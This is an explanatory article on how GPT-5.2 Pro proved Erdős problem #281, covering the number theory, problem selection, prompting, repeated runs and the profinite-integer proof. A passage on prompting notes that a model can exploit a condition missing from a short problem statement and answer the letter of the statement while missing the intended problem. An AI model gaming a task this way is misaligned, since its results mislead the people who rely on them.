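# How Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem #281

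## The question Erdős and Graham asked, and the tools used on it

Erdős problem #281 is a number theory question that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham published in 1980. It concerns sets of integers that share a remainder, such as those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. If an infinite list of divisors produces sets that together cover almost all integers, whichever remainder is chosen for each divisor, the problem asks whether some finite initial part of the list must already cover nearly all of them, again for every choice of remainders. In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer and startup founder, gave the question to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced a correct proof that the answer is yes. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's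 *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Soon afterwards a commenter noticed that two older theorems, one from 1936 and one in a 1966 textbook, together already implied the answer. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI work on Erdős's questions, therefore lists #281 among the AI results that proved redundant with the literature.

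The number 281 comes from the Erdős Problems site, an online catalogue that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains.

### Congruence classes, density and the uncovered set

The congruence class a (mod n) consists of all integers that leave remainder a when divided by the whole number n, called the modulus. For example, the class 2 (mod 5) contains −3, 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on in both directions.

One integer in every five belongs to that class, so it has density 1/5. The density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the integers from 1 to N that belong to it. Some sets have no density because this share has no limit. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the integers up to 999, about 5/9 of those up to 1,999, and 1/9 again up to 9,999. For such sets mathematicians use the upper density, which is the limit superior of the shares (here 5/9) and always exists.

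When we choose several moduli and one remainder for each, the integers in none of the resulting classes form the uncovered set. If the moduli are 2 and 3 and both remainders are 0, the classes are the even numbers and the multiples of 3. The uncovered set is then 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and so on, which is two of every six integers, so its density is 1/3. With any finite list of moduli, the pattern repeats with a fixed period (here 6) and the density is a fraction. With an infinite list, the pattern may not repeat, and the uncovered set may have no density.

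### The question

Erdős and Graham posed the problem in *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* (1980), a 128-page survey of open questions with a chapter on covering congruences, the study of how congruence classes can cover the integers. Erdős had worked on the subject since at least 1950, and in 1995 he wrote that another of its problems was perhaps his favourite.

Let n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … be an infinite sequence of moduli, all greater than 1. Suppose that, for every choice of remainders aᵢ, the integers that belong to none of the classes aᵢ mod nᵢ have density 0. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there must then be a k such that, for every choice of remainders, the integers that belong to none of the first k classes have density less than ε.

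Let D(k) be the largest uncovered share that any choice of residues leaves after the first k moduli. This maximum exists because only n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ combinations of remainders matter at that stage. D(k) never rises as k grows, and Erdős and Graham asked whether it must shrink to 0.

The conclusion requires a single k that works for every residue choice, which is much stronger than each choice having its own k. Suppose that each choice, taken alone, eventually brings the density of uncovered integers below ε. One choice might need 10 moduli to do this, another 1,000, and another a million. There are infinitely many choices, and there is no obvious upper limit on how many moduli they need. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

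Even for one fixed choice of residues, the full infinite collection of classes can leave an uncovered set of density 0 while every finite stage leaves a large share uncovered. For example, take the powers of 4 (4, 16, 64, …) as the moduli and give the i-th modulus the remainder i. Every positive integer m lies in the class m (mod 4ᵐ), so no positive integer remains uncovered. But the classes have densities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …, which add up to only 1/3, so at least 2/3 of the integers are still uncovered after any finite number of classes.

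The powers of 4 fail the hypothesis of #281, so this is not a counterexample. If all remainders are 0, every class lies inside the multiples of 4, and 3/4 of the integers are never covered. The example does show that assuming density 0 for just one choice of remainders is not enough. A proof has to use the fact that *all* choices leave density 0, including choices quite different from the one under study.

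The converse has a short proof. Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, for every choice of residues, the first k classes leave a set of density less than ε uncovered. Any integer that the infinite list leaves uncovered is also left uncovered by the first k classes, so the final uncovered set has upper density less than ε. This holds for every ε > 0, so the set has density 0.

### When the moduli share no factors

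The answer was never in doubt for one large family of sequences, those in which no two moduli share a divisor greater than 1. Such moduli are called pairwise coprime, and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … are an example.

Start with 2, 3 and 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about coprime moduli, each combination of a remainder modulo 2, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5 corresponds to exactly one class modulo 30. An uncovered integer must avoid one remainder for each modulus, which leaves 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 of the 30 classes. The uncovered share is

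1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/30 = 4/15,

or about 0.267. The actual values of the chosen remainders play no part in this calculation. A different residue choice moves the uncovered integers around without changing how many there are.

Each further prime p multiplies the share by 1 − 1/p:

| Primes used | Uncovered share, for any residue choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 2, 3 | 0.333 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.267 |
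| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.229 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 0.208 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 0.192 |

So k = 6 works for ε = 0.2, whichever of the 30,030 combinations of remainders is chosen. The share goes to 0 as more primes are used, but slowly: getting it below 0.1 takes more than fifty primes.

The same reasoning covers every sequence of pairwise coprime moduli. The uncovered share after k steps is the product of the factors 1 − 1/nᵢ. Each factor is at most e^(−1/nᵢ), so the product goes to 0 whenever the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … is infinite. The hypothesis of #281 implies that the sum is infinite, because if it were finite, choosing every remainder to be 0 would leave a positive share of the integers uncovered. The hypothesis therefore gives the conclusion directly for coprime moduli. In mid-January 2026, the Erdős Problems page for #281 listed these observations about the sum, the easy converse, and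 no further progress.

### When they do

When moduli have common factors, the uncovered share depends on the remainders. For example, the classes 0 (mod 2), 0 (mod 3), 1 (mod 4), 1 (mod 6) and 11 (mod 12) cover every integer, so the uncovered share is 0. If all five remainders are 0 instead, the classes for 4, 6 and 12 fall inside the even numbers and cover nothing new, so the uncovered share is 1/3. The product rule for coprime moduli would give about 0.19, which is wrong in both cases.

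The test by sums also fails. If the moduli are all the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, …, the sum of 1/nᵢ grows without bound. But if every remainder is 0, the classes contain no odd numbers, so half of the integers remain uncovered.

This is why #281 was a nontrivial question for general sequences. When the moduli are coprime, D(k) is a product that can be found from a single choice of residues. When they have common factors, D(k) is a maximum over all combinations of residues, and the classes overlap differently from one combination to another. The number of combinations also grows rapidly, and is already 1,728 for the five moduli above.

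A related question of Erdős and Graham, #278, gives some idea of how irregular these overlaps are. It concerns the largest share of the integers that a finite set of moduli can cover with the best choice of remainders. Cambie (2025), in *Proving it is impossible; on Erdős problem #278*, gives evidence that this has no general answer, because the right formula changes with the structure of the moduli and some cases amount to a hard knapsack problem, the task of choosing items to make the best use of a limited capacity. Problem #281 instead involves the smallest share the moduli can cover, which is much simpler. According to the site's entry for *Problem #278*, R. J. Simpson observed in 1986 that coverage is smallest when all the remainders are equal. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, traces an equivalent statement, known as Rogers' theorem,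 to the 1966 textbook. This theorem later supplied the key step of the shorter proof.

### The Erdős Problems site and the word "open"

Erdős (1913–1996) scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers and in letters to colleagues. Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine for *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he started collecting them in early 2023 because he could not keep track of which had been solved. He built the site for his own use, and ChatGPT wrote the code. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible reading. Each problem has its own page with a status, and visitors have been able to comment there since August 2025. According to Quanta, the comments turned the site into a community where people without academic posts worked alongside Tao and other professionals.

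Feng and colleagues counted 1,179 problems on the site at the end of January 2026, 483 of them classed as solved. Most of the rest were labelled "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that in practice this means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on what is now #490 and recommended it to fellow students before he came across a 1976 paper that had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

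In autumn 2025 Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5, a predecessor of GPT-5.2, to look for existing solutions to every problem labeled "open". It found published solutions to ten, including #339, which comes from the same 1980 survey as #281. About 700 later works cite that survey, so a person would need a very long time to check them all for an answer to one question. #281 is not among the ten solved problems, or among the ten cases of noteworthy partial progress that Sawhney and Sellke report. By January 2026, its open status therefore rested on two failed searches, one by a person and a systematic one by GPT-5, both of which had missed the two older theorems.

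The label also doesn't show how difficult a problem is. Bloom has objected to using the catalogue as a yardstick for AI. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he explains that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had spent on them. Some are famous and have many partial results. Others had been forgotten until the site drew attention to them again.

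### GPT-5.2 Pro, Lean and Aristotle

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, about a month before Somani's attempt. Paid ChatGPT subscribers could choose between three versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes Instant as the fast version for everyday questions, Thinking as the version for deeper work such as coding and mathematics, and Pro as the version for difficult questions where a better answer justifies a longer wait. Developers could also use Pro through OpenAI's programming interface and set how much reasoning it did before answering. Through that interface, Pro cost $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), twelve times the price of the ordinary GPT-5.2.

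The published scores give only limited evidence of Pro's mathematical ability. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, OpenAI reported 40.3% for Thinking on the three easier tiers and 14.6% on the hardest, but gave no figure for Pro. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Pro scored 93.2% against 92.4% for Thinking, a small gain for the extra time and money.

*Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day of the release, describes a closer precedent for Somani's experiment. Researchers wanted to settle an open question in statistical learning theory, whether more data always reduces the expected error when one fits a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown spread. They asked GPT-5.2 Pro to solve it without giving it an outline or intermediate steps, and it produced a proof that the answer is yes. The researchers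 checked the proof and had outside specialists review it. OpenAI cautioned that such models can still make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions, and that expert judgment remains essential.

Two more facts about the model matter for later questions of originality. *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, which is decades after both of the older theorems. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, OpenAI disclosed neither the model's training data nor its training methods, so outsiders cannot simply look up whether the data included an earlier proof.

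Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof written in its own formal language. A Lean version of the #281 proof exists. Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, writes such proofs. In early January 2026, hobbyists on the Erdős Problems site were already using it to check GPT-5.2 Pro's output on another problem, #728. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement it proves is true, but a mathematician still has to judge whether that statement is the one Erdős had in mind.

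## Choosing the problem and prompting the model

Neel Somani had written software, founded a startup, and worked as a quantitative researcher, applying mathematics to financial markets. In January 2026 he was testing how well OpenAI's newest model could do mathematics. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, an extract from a TechCrunch article of 14 January, quotes him as wanting "to establish a baseline" for when language models can solve open problems and where they struggle.

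The test produced two results about a week apart, first on problem #397 and then on #281. They are easy to confuse because Somani used the same model for both and the press was still covering the first when he announced the second.

### The first result: problem #397

On the weekend of 10–11 January, Somani gave GPT-5.2 Pro a question about central binomial coefficients. The n-th of these, written B(n) here, is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n, so the sequence begins 2, 6, 20, 70, 252. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for one product of these numbers to equal another, if no n appears twice.

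It can happen in infinitely many ways. The Erdős Problems entry for *Problem #397* credits Somani, using ChatGPT, with the negative answer and gives a formula. For any whole number a ≥ 2, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

B(a) × B(2a+2) × B(c) = B(a+1) × B(2a) × B(c+1).

With a = 2, for example, c is 49 and the equation reads B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50). The general formula takes only a few lines to check. Consecutive coefficients have the ratio B(n+1)/B(n) = 2(2n+1)/(n+1). Dividing both sides of the formula by B(a) × B(2a) × B(c) turns it into a statement about such ratios:

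B(2a+2)/B(2a) = B(a+1)/B(a) × B(c+1)/B(c).

After cancelling, what remains to be shown is

(2c+1)/(c+1) = (4a+1)(4a+3) / (2(2a+1)²).

The choice of c makes the two numerators equal and the two denominators equal, so the formula holds for every a. The case a = 1 is excluded only because B(2) would then appear twice on the right.

According to TechCrunch, Somani pasted the problem into ChatGPT, let it think for 15 minutes and came back to a full solution. Dataconomy's *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* explicitly links that time to #397. TechCrunch also reports that the model used standard facts about factorials, primes and Pascal's triangle, then found a 2013 post on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, in which Noam Elkies of Harvard gave an elegant solution to a similar problem. Somani then read the model's proof and used Aristotle to produce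 a Lean version. Delante's *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026) reports that the Erdős Problems site changed the problem's status to "disproved (Lean)".

TechCrunch wrote that the model's proof for #397 differed from Elkies's work in important ways and was more complete. Delante went further, calling it an original solution, in contrast to earlier cases in which AI had only found a forgotten paper. The site's own entry, as it stood on 14 January, is more cautious about its originality. Someone had already asked the same question on MathOverflow, and Elkies had answered with a different construction that also produces solutions. According to the entry, it was not yet clear whether his construction gives infinitely many solutions, but it probably can. If so, the problem could easily have been solved using a web page that had been public for more than twelve years.

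The formula differs from what Elkies wrote, and it settles the question without further work. But the model had his post available while it was reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of what it could have done unaided. The problem also seems to have been fairly easy once someone looked for identities of this kind, since a commenter called SharkyKesa soon added further families of solutions. In *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* (2026), Harvey reports Tao's caution that successes of this sort involved the easiest of Erdős's problems.

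### The second result: problem #281

TechCrunch's article appeared before Somani announced anything about #281. The article's references to 15 minutes and an "unexpected discovery" are therefore about #397, as is the MathOverflow post.

Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* dates the submission of #281 to the following Saturday, 17 January. Somani shared the ChatGPT conversation through a public link. It consists of one prompt and one answer, and the model reasoned for 41 minutes before answering. The prompt appears to be the statement from the Erdős Problems site, copied word for word. It doesn't suggest a method or break the task into steps. The answer was a complete proof based on ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics far from the covering arguments that Erdős and Graham had in mind.

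A public link of this kind covers only one conversation, so it cannot show whether Somani had already tried the same question in another one, or how many other problems he had pasted in during the week after #397. There is also no record of how he picked #281 from the several hundred problems then listed as open, or of whether the model searched the web while working on it. These gaps make it harder to judge the result against Somani's stated aim, because a baseline has to include the problems the model failed to solve.

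They also mean nobody can repeat his procedure exactly. The prompt is simple enough to copy, but the decisions around it have to come from other sources, mainly people who were using the same family of models on the same catalogue.

### Which problem to try

On the GitHub wiki he started to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems, Tao writes that it is hard to judge a problem's difficulty in advance without an expert review of the literature. His rule of thumb is that if Erdős stated a problem only once and there is little record of follow-up work, it may well belong to the "long tail" of under-explored questions, many of which current AI tools can handle.

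Problem #281 fitted this description well because its page was nearly empty. Its subject also helped. According to Quanta Magazine, most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics.

The rule can mislead because a thin record can also mean that someone solved the problem long ago under another name. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price learned this a few weeks before Somani's attempts. They had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, and early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to #333. He said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first solution a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the question. Quanta quotes Barreto, who said he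 had "fallen for this twice now", asking everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the two mathematicians who used GPT-5 to look for forgotten solutions, was browsing the catalogue one evening in October 2025 when he came upon #339. According to Scientific American, he was suspicious because it seemed too straightforward to still be open. He had seen similar conjectures before, and the problem did turn out to have a published solution.

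The features that make a problem promising for a language model are therefore also reasons to search the literature. An ordinary search would probably not have been enough for #281, since GPT-5's search had already missed the two older theorems. A more thorough search would look for results about the problem's objects in neighbouring fields, using those fields' names for them.

It also helps to check whether someone has already tried the problem with a similar model. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, records attempts on Erdős problems and MathOverflow questions, most of them with GPT-5.2 Pro. Reviewers can label an attempt "known" if the output reproduces an existing result, "trivial" if it follows immediately from standard results, or "technicality" if it answers the statement as written but misses the intended problem. The last can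 happen with short statements, which are convenient to paste but may leave out a condition. A model can exploit the omission without a casual reader noticing.

The person choosing the problem should also consider who will check the proof. Checking the formula for #397 takes only school algebra, but checking the proof for #281 takes measure theory, and a reader without that training could easily miss an error. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains, and he relies on Barreto to find people who do.

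This approach suits someone who hopes to solve a problem, but a baseline requires a different selection, because picking the problems that look easiest will overstate the model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark in August 2026 by selecting 68 of the 652 problems then open, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty, and they gave every AI system the same problems and the same budget. An individual can do something similar on a small scale by listing ten or twenty problems before starting and keeping every result.

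### What to put in the prompt

The simplest option is to paste the statement and nothing else, as Somani appears to have done. This makes it easy to see what the person contributed. It also avoids mistakes in paraphrasing. In #281, for example, omitting "for every choice" from the hypothesis would make the claim false.

Others have added guidance, usually to stop the model from giving up. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was. Barreto described this to Quanta as "gaslighting" the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than half a century. OpenAI's prompt told the model not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another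 50-year-old math conjecture*.

Giving a model only the problem's statement has some of the same effect, because the statement doesn't mention that the problem is open. A model may still recognise the wording from its training data, or find the problem's page if it can search the web.

Price had his best-known success using a guided prompt on problem #1196, which had been open for about 60 years. The problem concerns primitive sets, collections of integers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he got the solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, a successor to the model Somani used. The prompt circulated widely, and readers of the discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* noticed its instruction not to search the internet. One thought this instruction was the key, since the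 model might otherwise have concluded that the problem could not be solved. Another replied that the model had been trained on the internet anyway.

| Problem | Model | Prompt | Web search | Reasoning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #397 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Problem pasted in | Model found a related MathOverflow post | About 15 minutes |
| #281 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Statement pasted in, apparently verbatim | Not recorded | 41 minutes |
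| #1196 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Statement with added guidance | Prompt told the model not to search | About 80 minutes |

Three successes on three different problems can't show which kind of prompt works best. That would require running #281 many times with and without encouragement, which nobody reported doing. Barreto and Price's observation is the most relevant evidence, since they used the same generation of model on the same catalogue, but it is still an impression from experience. It seems reasonable to begin with the bare statement and add encouragement only if the model declines to attempt a proof or surveys partial results instead.

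Web search has a clearer trade-off. It can reveal an existing solution before anyone spends hours on a new one, and for #397 it led the model to Elkies's post. But it can also lead the model to a page that lists the problem as open, with the discouraging effect that Barreto and Price describe. And if the model does produce a proof, its searches make it harder to tell where the ideas came from. A user can avoid most of these problems by asking only for earlier results in one conversation with search on, then asking for a proof in a separate one with search off.

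### How many runs to make

Language models produce different answers to the same prompt, so one failure is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. After an unreleased internal model had solved several problems, Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Pro five independent attempts at each, and only a few of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI researchers ran a similar check on three other results, with fewer than ten identical attempts at each. The Pro model twice reproduced the main part of one, twice solved another, and never solved the third.

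Two successes in ten runs would suggest a chance of about 20% per run. At that rate, five runs have a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten runs have an 89% chance. If the chance per run is only 2%, ten runs have just an 18% chance, and it is probably better to try another problem. Somani's single exchange on #281 is compatible with either rate. He may have been lucky, or he may have chosen a problem that GPT-5.2 Pro would solve almost every time.

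An individual can repeat an attempt several times without spending much time or money. Five runs of 41 minutes take under three and a half hours one after another. Through OpenAI's API, an answer that used 100,000 output tokens would have cost $16.80 at the January 2026 price. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem in their benchmark, enough for more than a dozen such runs.

Reading the results takes more work, because each extra run can also produce another convincing but wrong proof. Price gives each solution to a fresh instance of the chatbot to check, and repeats the process until something workable remains. A new conversation helps because the model doesn't start from its own earlier reasoning, but this kind of check can still miss errors. Soon after Somani shared his conversation, someone gave the same prompt to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which returned a much shorter proof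 in much less time. Anthropic's Claude Opus compared the two proofs and wrongly judged them equivalent. DeepSeek's proof relied on the claim that if every finite stage leaves at least a fixed share of the integers uncovered, the infinite list must do so as well, and the powers of 4 are a counterexample to that step.

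## The proof GPT-5.2 Pro wrote, step by step

DeepSeek's argument failed at the step from the finite stages to the infinite list of moduli, which any proof of #281 has to handle. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof handles this step in the profinite integers, a larger number system that contains the ordinary integers. According to Okonkwo, it combines Haar measure, a notion of size for sets in that system, with a theorem about long-run averages and a compactness argument.

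The proof first fixes a choice of residues. If its classes left a positive share of the larger system uncovered, some other choice would leave a positive share of the ordinary integers uncovered, which would contradict the hypothesis. So for every choice, the uncovered share goes to 0 as more classes are included, and compactness gives a single k that works for all choices.

The model used Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem to handle the averages. A more elementary fact about integrals, Fatou's lemma, came up when people checked the proof and is enough for this step.

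### Density at an infinite step

DeepSeek's claim that densities carry over to the infinite list is false for the powers of 4, because residues can be chosen to cover every positive integer. A variant with smaller moduli also covers the negative integers.

We can take the moduli 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, where the i-th modulus is 2^(i+1), and list the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. At step i, we remove every integer congruent to the i-th integer on the list modulo 2^(i+1).

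| Step | Integer on the list | Class removed | Share still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (mod 4) | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (mod 8) | 0.625 |
| 3 | −1 | 15 (mod 16) | 0.563 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (mod 32) | 0.531 |
| 5 | −2 | 62 (mod 64) | 0.516 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 (mod 128) | 0.508 |

The classes have densities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1/2, so at least half of the integers remain after any finite number of steps. But every integer has a position on the list and is removed by the step with the same number. For example, 1,003 is in position 2,006, so it is removed by step 2,006. No integer remains after all the steps, so the final uncovered set has density 0.

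After 1,000 steps, the survivors still make up about half of the integers, but none lies between −499 and 500. After a million steps, the empty stretch is a thousand times as long. If we count only up to a fixed N, we eventually find no survivors, however large N is.

This is possible because density is not countably additive, meaning that the density of an infinite union of disjoint sets can differ from the sum of their densities. A single integer has density 0, yet all the integers together have density 1. A measure must be countably additive, so no measure on the integers can give every integer the same size and the whole set size 1. If each integer had size 0, the total would be 0, and if each had the same positive size, the total would be infinite. The proof therefore needs a larger space.

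On Hacker News, where the user sequin posted DeepSeek's proof, the reader Davidzheng refuted its key claim with a different example. This example keeps only the integers whose remainder modulo 6ⁿ is at least 2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Step n removes at most 2ⁿ/6ⁿ = 1/3ⁿ of the integers, and 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … is 1/2, so at least half remain at every finite stage. But every non-negative integer m is removed once 2ⁿ exceeds m, because its remainder modulo 6ⁿ is then m itself. Davidzheng's example removes many classes per modulus, whereas #281 allows only one, but the example with moduli 4, 8, 16, … shows that the claim fails even with one class per modulus.

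Another reader in the thread, who did not know ergodic theory, could somewhat follow DeepSeek's proof but could not follow GPT-5.2's at all. DeepSeek's proof is easier to read partly because it leaves out the difficult step.

### The profinite integers and Haar measure

A profinite integer is a consistent list of remainders, one for each modulus 2, 3, 4, 5, …. For example, if the remainder modulo 12 is 7, then the remainder modulo 4 must be 3 and the remainder modulo 6 must be 1. Every ordinary integer gives such a list. The integer 7 has remainders 1, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 0 modulo 2 through 7, and remainder 7 for every larger modulus.

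Other consistent lists come from no ordinary integer. One example is the list of remainders of the infinite sum 1! + 2! + 3! + 4! + …. The sum is infinite, but its remainder modulo any n is well defined, because n! and every later term are multiples of n. Its remainders modulo 6, 24, 120 and 720 are 3, 9, 33 and 153. The remainders of a non-negative integer would eventually stop changing, and those of a negative integer would eventually stay a fixed distance below the modulus, as −1 gives 5, 23, 119 and 719. The remainders of the infinite sum do neither.

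We add profinite integers by adding their remainders, so we can shift a set of them by any profinite integer. Haar measure, written μ, is the only countably additive way to assign sizes to sets of profinite integers so that the whole space has size 1 and shifting a set doesn't change its size.

These properties imply that each congruence class modulo n has measure 1/n. The profinite integers split into n classes according to their remainder modulo n. The classes are shifts of one another, so they have equal measure, and their measures add up to 1. This agrees with the density of the corresponding class of ordinary integers.

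A single profinite integer has measure 0, because for every n it lies inside a class of measure 1/n. The ordinary integers are countably many of these points, so together they also have measure 0. A set of profinite integers can therefore have large measure and contain no ordinary integers.

Now fix a residue choice a₁, a₂, a₃, … for the moduli n₁, n₂, n₃, …. Let Cₖ be the set of profinite integers that avoid the first k classes, meaning that their remainder modulo nᵢ differs from aᵢ for every i up to k. Let L be the least common multiple of the first k moduli. Whether a profinite integer belongs to Cₖ depends only on its remainder modulo L. If r of the L possible remainders avoid all k classes, then

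μ(Cₖ) = r/L.

The ordinary integers left uncovered after k classes are those with the same r remainders modulo L, so their density is also r/L. In the example, the first three moduli are 4, 8 and 16, so L is 16. The three classes cover 4, 2 and 1 of the 16 remainders, which leaves nine, so both the measure and the density are 9/16.

At every finite stage, then, the measure and the density are the same number.

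### What survives every class

Let C be the set of profinite integers that belong to none of the infinitely many classes. It is the intersection of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each of which contains the next. Because μ is countably additive,

μ(C) = the limit of μ(Cₖ) as k grows.

This follows from grouping the removed profinite integers by which class removes them first. These groups do not overlap, and together they make up everything outside C, so their measures add up to 1 − μ(C). The first k measures add up to 1 − μ(Cₖ), and these partial sums converge to the total.

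DeepSeek's claim about densities is therefore correct once Haar measure replaces density. In the example with moduli 4, 8, 16, …, the set C has measure about 0.503. It contains no ordinary integer, which is possible because the ordinary integers have measure 0.

If a sequence of moduli satisfies the hypothesis of #281, μ(C) must be 0. For example, if the moduli are the primes and every remainder is 0, C consists of the profinite integers that no prime divides. There are infinitely many, including 1 and −1, but their measure is the product of the factors 1 − 1/p over all primes p, which is 0.

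To prove this in general, suppose that μ(C) is positive for some residue choice. The hypothesis concerns ordinary integers, and C may not contain any, so the proof has to use C to produce a set of ordinary integers with positive upper density.

### Averaging over shifts

The proof replaces the sequence 1, 2, 3, … with x+1, x+2, x+3, …, where x can be any profinite integer, and counts the terms that lie in C. For a positive integer N, let f_N(x) be the share of the numbers n from 1 to N for which x+n lies in C. In the example, f_N(0) is 0 for every N because C contains no ordinary integer.

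The average of f_N(x) over all x, weighted by Haar measure, is μ(C). For a fixed n, the profinite integers x for which x+n lies in C form a shifted copy of C, so their measure is μ(C). The average of f_N is the mean of N such measures.

For each N there must be some x with f_N(x) at least μ(C), because a function cannot be below its average everywhere. But different N might require different x, and the proof needs a single x for which the limit superior of f_N(x) is at least μ(C), meaning that f_N(x) comes near μ(C) or exceeds it for infinitely many N.

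The reverse Fatou inequality supplies it. For functions whose values all lie between 0 and 1, the inequality is

average of (lim sup f_N) ≥ lim sup of (average of f_N).

Here the right-hand side is μ(C), so the limit superior of f_N(x) averages at least μ(C), and it must be at least μ(C) for some x.

To prove the inequality, for each M let g_M(x) be the supremum (roughly, the largest value) of f_N(x) over all N ≥ M. Since g_M(x) is never smaller than f_M(x), its average is at least μ(C). As M grows, g_M(x) decreases to the limit superior of f_N(x). All the values lie between 0 and 1, so by a standard theorem on integrals, the averages of g_M converge to the average of the limit superior, which is therefore also at least μ(C).

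In its usual form, Fatou's lemma bounds the limit inferior: the average of the limit inferior is at most the limit inferior of the averages. This would not help here. For example, if functions alternate between being 1 on the left half of a space and 1 on the right half, and are 0 elsewhere, each has average 1/2, but their limit inferior is 0 at every point. Their limit superior is 1 everywhere, as the reverse inequality allows. The reverse form follows from applying the usual one to 1 − f_N(x), the share of the numbers x+1, …, x+N that lie outside C.

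The proof depends on the shares never exceeding 1, because without an upper bound, values can go to 0 at almost every point while their average does not. For example, the function that equals N from 0 to 1/N and 0 on the rest of the interval from 0 to 1 has average 1 for every N, but at any point other than 0, its value is 0 once N is large enough.

### Turning the shift into new remainders

The averaging argument gives a profinite integer x for which the numbers n with x+n in C have positive upper density. By the definition of C, x+n does not have remainder aᵢ modulo nᵢ for any i. Subtracting x gives the equivalent condition

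n ≢ aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ) for every i.

Although x may not be an ordinary integer, it has an ordinary remainder modulo each nᵢ, so aᵢ − x also has one, which we call bᵢ. The numbers n are then exactly the positive integers in the uncovered set for the residue choice b₁, b₂, b₃, …, so this set has positive upper density. But by the hypothesis of #281, that set has density 0.

This contradiction shows that μ(C) = 0. The argument works for any initial choice a₁, a₂, a₃, …, so for every residue choice the density left uncovered after k classes goes to 0 as k grows.

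The contradiction comes from the new choice b, because the proof assumes that *every* residue choice leaves an uncovered set of density 0. The uncovered set for the original choice a could well have density 0.

Using an ordinary integer as the shift would not help, because it would move the uncovered set without changing its density. If x were 5, for example, every remainder would fall by 5 and the set would move five places to the left. A profinite shift can subtract 5 modulo 16, 21 modulo 32 and 85 modulo 128, so it can rearrange the classes in ways that no ordinary integer can.

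The example with moduli 4, 8, 16, … shows how much difference this makes. Let x be a profinite integer whose remainders modulo the powers of 2 are those of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + … (its remainders modulo odd numbers do not matter here). Subtracting x gives these new classes:

| Modulus | Old remainder | Remainder of x | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
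| 32 | 2 | 21 | 13 |
| 64 | 62 | 21 | 41 |
| 128 | 3 | 85 | 46 |
| 256 | 253 | 85 | 168 |

The old classes left no integers uncovered. The new classes, taken over the infinite list of moduli, leave 129 of the integers from 1 to 256 uncovered, and 515 of those from 1 to 1,024. As N grows, the share of integers from 1 to N left uncovered approaches μ(C), about 0.503.

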